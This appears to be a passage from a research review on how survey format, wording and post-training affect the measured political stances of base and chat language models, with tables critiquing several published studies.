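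Loaded terms had a larger effect in multiple choice than in free text for nine of the ten models. Among the open-weight models, they reversed the side the model supported in 24.0 percent of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8 percent of free-text pairs. Reversals were less common among the closed models, at 7.3 percent in multiple choice and 1.2 percent in free text. Before collecting the data, the researchers had wrongly predicted that loaded terms would have a stronger effect in free text.

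For questions built on a political assumption, free text showed the stronger effect in eight of the ten models, but the tasks differed. In multiple choice, the model rated the claim that immigration depresses wages, while in free text it had to explain how immigration depresses wages, which encourages it to accept the claim. The multiple-choice results also reflect a tendency to agree. In about a fifth of the topic and country combinations, the open-weight models on average agreed with the statements from both political sides. This tendency accounts for 38 percent of the measured effect.

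On individual issues, the format mattered more than the main conclusion suggests. Across the seven open-weight models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of matched cases. Some mismatches may reflect a neutral score in one format rather than a true reversal, and judge errors must account for others. Still, on nearly three issues in ten, a researcher using only multiple choice would have reported a position that the same model's writing did not support.

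Some newer models still evade questions, though how often they do so now varies widely. GPT-6 Luna gave a usable rating for all of the study's plain survey questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 92 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for only 48 percent, even after repeated attempts. Most of Gemini's other replies gave an overview of the issue without a rating, and allowing longer answers made no difference.

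### Requests that people actually make

Few people ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a proposition, but many ask it to write something. *IssueBench* measures the stance models take when they answer such requests. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations and selected those that asked for help with writing about political matters. Graduate students replaced the topic of each request with a blank and removed any wording that favoured a side, but kept the spelling mistakes. Combining the resulting 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, gives 2.49 million prompts. The researchers ran the prompts from a sample of 1,000 templates on eight chat models from 2024 and collected five responses to each.

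Refusals almost disappeared when the prompt named the issue neutrally. Seven of the eight models had no issue on which most responses were refusals, and the eighth had one. With the Political Compass prompts, by contrast, most models seldom chose an answer unless the prompt forced them to. The models were willing to write about politics but unwilling to state an opinion as their own.

They also often took sides. On 180 of the 212 issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's responses fell into the same stance category, which was neutral for 69 issues and favourable or unfavourable for 111. Some of the one-sided cases are uncontroversial, since the list includes issues such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, but others are controversial. GPT-4o-mini almost always wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided, though it almost always wrote neutrally about the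 ethics of abortion.

A forced-choice question would have hidden that difference, because the model would have had to pick a side on both issues. A survey of the model's stated opinions would also have hidden it if the model had disclaimed any view on either. But the stance in its response to a neutral request is a default, and users could easily change it by asking for a different one. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly favourable texts on 167 issues when the prompt described the issue as good, and mostly unfavourable texts on 197 when the prompt described it as bad.

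For 20 issues, *IssueBench* compared the models with American visitors to a political quiz website who identified as Democratic or Republican voters. The score it used, which runs from −1 to 1, is the share of supporting responses minus the share of opposing ones. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. Questionnaires that forced a choice had found a lean in the same direction. But *IssueBench* has no multiple-choice version of its prompts, so it can't show how much the format changed the size of the lean.

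The comparison with voters also mixes formats. The voters had to answer yes or no, while the models could write neutral texts that counted for neither side. A score of 0.4 could mean that 70 percent of voters were in favour and 30 percent against, or that 40 percent of a model's texts were favourable and 60 percent neutral. Neutral texts move a model's score toward zero and make the model look more moderate, so they are unlikely to explain why the models were more extreme than the voters of either party on 10 of the 20 issues. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats were almost evenly split at −0.04, and the models scored about −0.5.

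## Comparing a base model with its chat version

*IssueBench* covers only chat models, so it can't show whether their leanings come from pretraining or post-training. To find out, researchers have to ask a chat model and its base model the same questions. Several teams have done this but disagree even about which version answers more consistently. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured consistency differently.

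### What a fair comparison needs

The comparison should use two models of the same family and size, the same questions, balanced option orders, and a method of reading the answer that works for both models. If the base model sees a solved example, the chat model should see it too.

Researchers also need to report answers that take no side. Suppose the two versions of a model answer a question about a new tax as follows.

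| Version | In favour | Against | Neutral or refused | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 30% | 2% | 28% |
| Chat | 32% | 24% | 40% | 4% |

In this invented case, post-training made the model take sides less often without changing which side it favours. Among the answers that take a side, 57 percent are in favour in both versions. If one drops only the unusable answers, support appears to fall from 56 to 33 percent, because answers that take no side still count towards the total.

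None of the matched studies described below meets all of these conditions, so each result needs checking against the ones its design left out.

### Altered wordings in Llama 2

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They altered Pew questions in ways known to shift people's answers, for instance by making a question leading or by asking about forbidding something instead of allowing it. They also made changes that usually have little effect on people's answers, such as adding typos and scrambling letters. Each model had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers collected 50 valid answers to every version of a question.

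They concluded that base models react more to the meaningful changes, especially to wording, and chat models react more to the typing errors. The table shows the average shift in percentage points for three of the meaningful changes. Positive numbers are shifts in the direction expected of people.

| Change | Base 7B | Base 13B | Base 70B | Chat 7B | Chat 13B | Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
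| "Allow" or "forbid" | −60.4 | −55.1 | −42.2 | −7.1 | −7.3 | +4.0 |
| Leading question | +1.9 | −11.9 | +7.3 | +1.1 | +1.9 | +11.1 |
| Middle option added or removed | +1.1 | −3.5 | +12.2 | +20.1 | +21.3 | +26.5 |

The conclusion about wording rests mainly on the top row, which label bias alone could have produced. The shift in that row is the share answering "B. No" to one version of the question minus the share answering "A. Yes" to the other. A model that picked "A" 80 percent of the time, whatever the question, would score 20 − 80 = −60. For the leading questions, the shift is the difference between two shares of "A" answers, so a constant pull toward "A" cancels out. On these questions, the base and chat models show no consistent difference.

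Their test of option order is hard to use. The base models scored 25, 46 and 5 points, and the chat models scored −10, −9 and −0.5. Depending on how one reads its letters, the printed formula compares either the same option in last and first place or two different options that each stand first. Under both readings, a positive score does not mean a preference for the first option, which is the human tendency the test was meant to detect.

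The result for typing errors and scrambled letters is also ambiguous. The chat model showed the larger effect in 21 of 27 comparisons, and its effects were on average 68 percent larger. But a typing error in the question should have little effect on a model that chooses mostly by option letter, so a base model can look robust because it makes little use of the text. The 70B pair, which needed the fewest attempts to give valid answers, differed less. Of 12 separate tests, the base version showed a significant effect in one and the chat version in three.

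The researchers sampled single tokens, discarding any that were not option letters, until they had 50 valid answers. This has the same effect as rescaling first-token probabilities. A check on 100 questions shows how much they discarded.

| Size | Tokens sampled per valid answer, base | Tokens sampled per valid answer, chat |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 139 | 66 |
| 13B | 114 | 26 |
| 70B | 45 | 4 |

Post-training made valid answers more common at every size. The absolute rates may understate what both versions can do, because Llama 2's chat models tend to begin a reply with a space token, so a reply limited to one token can end before the answer.

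The discarded tokens can also mean different things for base and chat models. When Tjuatja and colleagues tried GPT-4, it gave only about 21 valid answers in 50, and on the questions where it gave none, its replies tended to start with "As" or "This". Longer replies included phrases such as "As a language model", which usually introduce a refusal. A stray token from a base model may instead begin another plausible continuation of the document. Researchers who count both as invalid cannot distinguish declining to answer from not recognising the format.

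### The European values survey

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites an earlier study, *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026), as having found that surveys can't be used to assess base models. The earlier study doesn't make that claim, but its figures support a weaker one.

The researchers gave 32 models ten questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey, in eight languages with human translations. Each question had a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. They put the options in all 120 possible orders, labelled them with either letters or numbers, and ended the prompt in three different ways, which makes 5,760 prompts per question across the eight languages. For each prompt they recorded only the label with the highest first-token probability.

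The main measure is the share of prompts that produce a model's most common answer, which would be 20 percent if the model chose at random among the five options. The same share was also calculated after merging the scale into agree, neutral and disagree, where random choice would give 40 percent. A further measure is how many bits of information the option order gives about the merged answer. It is 0 if the order has no influence and about 1.5 if the model always picks the same position.

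| Model | Most common of five answers, base → chat | Most common of three, base → chat | Information from order, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6% → 62.7% | 50.0% → 76.6% | 0.93 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% → 44.0% | 60.1% → 73.0% | 0.65 → 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.0% → 55.8% | 63.2% → 66.2% | 0.43 → 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38.0% → 50.7% | 61.6% → 56.7% | 0.53 → 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% → 42.3% | 65.6% → 64.2% | 0.30 → 0.25 |
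| Gemma 2 27B | 20.9% → 25.1% | 40.8% → 43.3% | 1.20 → 0.35 |

In all 14 matched pairs in the data, the chat version was more consistent on the five-point scale and less affected by option order than its base model. This difference holds across five model families and sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, which is strong evidence that it is general.

Base and chat scores overlap, though, so the difference does not separate usable models from unusable ones. Labat and colleagues kept only models that scored above 40 percent for further study, and all seven that qualified were chat models. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B just missed the cutoff with 40.0 percent, while the chat version of Mistral Nemo passed with 40.5. Several chat models scored close to chance, including Gemma 2 27B and Aya Expanse 32B (22.7 percent), so a rule against surveying models that score near chance would exclude them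 too.

When the scale is merged into agree, disagree and neutral, the Qwen2.5 base models at 7 and 32 billion parameters gave slightly more consistent answers than their chat versions. Much of the chat models' advantage on the full scale in this family comes from choosing consistently between answers such as "agree" and "agree strongly". For Llama 3.1, the chat models' advantage is large on both scales.

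Recording only the top label also makes near-ties look like contradictions. A base model that gives agreement a probability of 0.34 in one order and 0.31 in another may change its recorded answer, though its probabilities have barely changed. Some base models give near-even answers that still lean slightly but consistently one way, and the study therefore can't rule out such leanings. Lerner and Yvon set surveys aside because of how base models respond to a question's phrasing, but the study provides no evidence about this because it didn't test paraphrases.

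In the same data, the language of the question gave 0.38 bits of information about the answers of Qwen2.5 72B's chat version and 0.07 bits about those of its base version. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that post-training created different values in different languages. When option order strongly influences the answer, language has less room to affect it, so the base model could have language differences that the method fails to detect.

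### A study in which base models were more consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found the opposite. They had GPT-4 write about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. Their main comparisons used base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B, with the answer options in random order. The base versions were more consistent across related questions on a topic and, except for Llama 3, across paraphrases.

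The two studies disagree mostly because they define consistency differently. Moore and colleagues compared full probability distributions instead of the top answers. For each set of questions, they found a central distribution and averaged how far the others were from it, using a measure based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A score of 0 means the distributions are identical. With two possible answers, the maximum is 0.46, which a model gets if it is certain of one answer half the time and of the other the rest of the time.

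This measure rewards near-even answers. A model that gives 50–50 to everything scores 0, which is perfect consistency. The table compares the two definitions for three hypothetical models that answer two paraphrases of a question. (The scores are an original calculation with the square root of the divergence, which reproduces the stated maximum.)

| Probability of "yes" to each paraphrase | Inconsistency score | Same top answer? |
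|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.01 | No |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.12 | No |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.46 | No |

All three models are equally inconsistent by Labat and colleagues' method, while the top one would count as almost perfectly consistent by Moore and colleagues' measure. That measure is reasonable, because a model that is unsure both times differs from one that is certain of opposite answers. But a low score on it doesn't show that a model has a stable view.

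The base version of Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.12 across related questions, and the chat version had 0.19. The base version stayed between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic. The chat version ranged from 0, on topics such as women's rights, to 0.45, which is near the maximum, and scored about 0.4 on euthanasia. One would expect this pattern if post-training made the answers more decisive, because a decisive model has very low inconsistency where its answers agree and very high inconsistency where they don't.

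Some of the chat model's inconsistency may reflect a reasonable position. The questions on euthanasia ask whether it should be legal and whether people could misuse it if it were. Someone can reasonably say yes to both, but the scoring counts the first yes as support and the second as opposition. A general tendency to say "yes" would produce the same inconsistency.

The prompts also differed, because the base models saw a solved example ("Is this a question?", answered "yes") and the chat models generally did not. The researchers also left out models that couldn't reliably answer with a letter, including most of the smaller ones. Labat and colleagues gave no examples and kept every model in their first round. The base models in the two studies therefore had very different chances of recognising the format.

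Moore and colleagues also report that multiple-choice answers are reasonably consistent with free text. They tested free text only on chat models, using Llama 3 to judge the stance of the paragraphs of arguments the models wrote. Most models were somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice. The results are evidence that large chat models' multiple-choice answers are related to what they write, but they can't be extended to base models.

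### Showing answered questions first

Base models handle a bare question badly partly because it gives them little indication of how the document should continue. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) address this by giving the model a partly completed questionnaire, a method they call questionnaire modelling.

They used the answers of 192 members of the Swiss parliament to a voting-advice questionnaire. The prompt shows 60 policy questions with one politician's "yes" or "no" answers, then asks one of seven questions about general attitudes. The researchers repeat this for every politician with a usable answer and average the results. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the model's rescaled probability of "yes" for politician $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if that politician said yes and 0 otherwise, then

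$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i.$$

A positive score means the model predicts more agreement than the politicians expressed. The score measures errors in predicting a group's answers, not how the model would answer for itself.

The answered questions solve the format problem by moving most of the probability to "yes" and "no". Without them, the two words were usually not even among the base models' ten most likely tokens, which made it impossible to calculate a bias. Random answers stabilised the results nearly as well as the politicians' real ones, which suggests that the examples mainly teach the format.

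In one case, post-training appears to reverse a bias, but the base model was split about evenly between "yes" and "no". On the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time, Llama 3.1 70B had a bias of +21.0 points before post-training and −26.5 after it. About 30 percent of the politicians agreed with the statement, so the average probability of "yes" was about 51 percent for the base model and about 3 percent for the chat model. An even split produces a positive bias on any statement that most of the politicians reject, so the base model's bias is not evidence that it supports stay-at-home parenting.

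The chat model's result is more informative. It predicted "no" almost regardless of the politician's other answers. The 8B chat model did the same, averaging about 1 percent for "yes", compared with 48 percent for its base version. Post-training clearly changed the models' predictions here, but it probably did not reverse an opinion, because the base models' predictions did not show one.

It is also unclear whether the base models used the politicians' answers well. The 70B base model predicted 54.5 percent of the answers correctly on average, compared with 83.9 percent for its chat version and 61.6 percent for always guessing the majority answer. On state security, the base model was right only 26.5 percent of the time, so the opposite predictions would have been right 73.5 percent of the time. It was picking up a pattern in the earlier answers and applying it in the wrong direction.

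Base models' bias scores varied less across 50 paraphrases of each question, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points for the 70B base model and 14.5 for its chat version. This is again partly because the base model's answers were close to even between "yes" and "no". Over all questions and politicians, its probability of "yes" had a standard deviation of 9 points, compared with 41 for the chat model.

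The most extreme pair is OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base version answered "no" in all 1,222 cases and the chat version in 1,156. Haller and colleagues note that the base model no longer always said "no" when they shortened the list of earlier questions, so the long prompt caused at least part of what looks like a bias that survived post-training. OLMo's published bias scores also contain an error. On redistribution, the base model's score is −70.3, but at most 52.3 percent of the politicians said yes, so the score could not have been lower than −52.3.

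### How well models predict party texts

Lerner and Yvon avoid questions altogether. They take speeches and election programmes from different parties and measure how much probability a model gives to each text. For a text $t$ of $L$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(t) = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}.$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The method works on both base and chat models and involves no options, labels or refusals.

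They tested five pairs from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. One of their datasets contains European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011 in 21 languages. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity for each political group, with the groups ordered roughly from left to right.

| Group | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 17.7 | 20.4 |
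| Greens/European Free Alliance | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| European People's Party | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Members outside any group | 21.7 | 25.2 |

Across the eight groups, the perplexities of the base and chat versions correlated at 0.99 for the Qwen and Llama pairs and 0.97 for Gemma. Lerner and Yvon conclude that a model's political fairness, by which they mean predicting all groups' texts equally well, comes from pretraining and hardly changes afterwards.

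The harder a group's speeches were for a base model to predict, the worse its chat version tended to translate them. Among party programmes in ten languages, those of nationalist and radical right parties were usually the hardest to predict, and those of social democrats were usually among the easiest.

However, a party's text can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to agreement, such as stock phrases, familiar subjects or a resemblance to documents in the training data. Low perplexity cannot simply mean agreement, because the table would then place Llama about equally close to the Socialists and to Europe of Freedom and Democracy, at the other end of the spectrum, and clearly further from the Greens. No survey of chat models has found a similar pattern.

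Perplexity also changes little with the words that carry a position. Suppose two 20-token sentences differ only in whether the speaker wants to "raise" or "cut" a tax, and a model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6 and "cut" 0.3. If the other tokens are equally likely in both, the one-bit difference is averaged over 20 tokens, so the perplexities differ by a factor of $2^{1/20}$, or 3.5 percent. For the base model, the lowest and highest group perplexities in the table differ by 23 percent. Differences in style and subject could therefore hide a strong preference on the policy itself.

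The correlation of 0.99 is also less striking than it looks, because the published perplexities of two unrelated base models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, have a correlation of 0.98 across the same groups. Some groups' speeches are evidently harder for any language model to predict, so the perplexities of two versions of one model would correlate strongly even if post-training had changed many of its stated opinions.

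### Which differences survive

Chat models are more decisive than their base versions, as shown by the top answers to the European survey, the spread of the predictions for Swiss politicians and the range of scores across topics. Option order also affects them less in every pair that Labat and colleagues tested, although the gap is small for some Qwen models.

Base models also give more unusable answers than their chat versions when the prompt contains only a question. Adding answered examples to the prompt largely removes the problem, and in *SimBench* even a very small base model put nearly all its probability on the answer tokens.

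*Whose Side Are You On?* found that models gave more neutral answers after post-training. This rise is probably real too, because the models could choose "neutral" and "not sure" before and after post-training. The size of such a rise depends on the training data, as Bhatia and colleagues found.

The evidence does not support the claim that base models hold more consistent values, because the measures used give good scores to answers split almost evenly between the options. It also does not support the claim that base models are more sensitive to wording, since label bias can explain that result in Llama 2. The evidence that post-training moves opinions in a particular political direction is weak. The Llama result on stay-at-home parenting is a plausible example, but it concerns predictions about politicians on a single statement.
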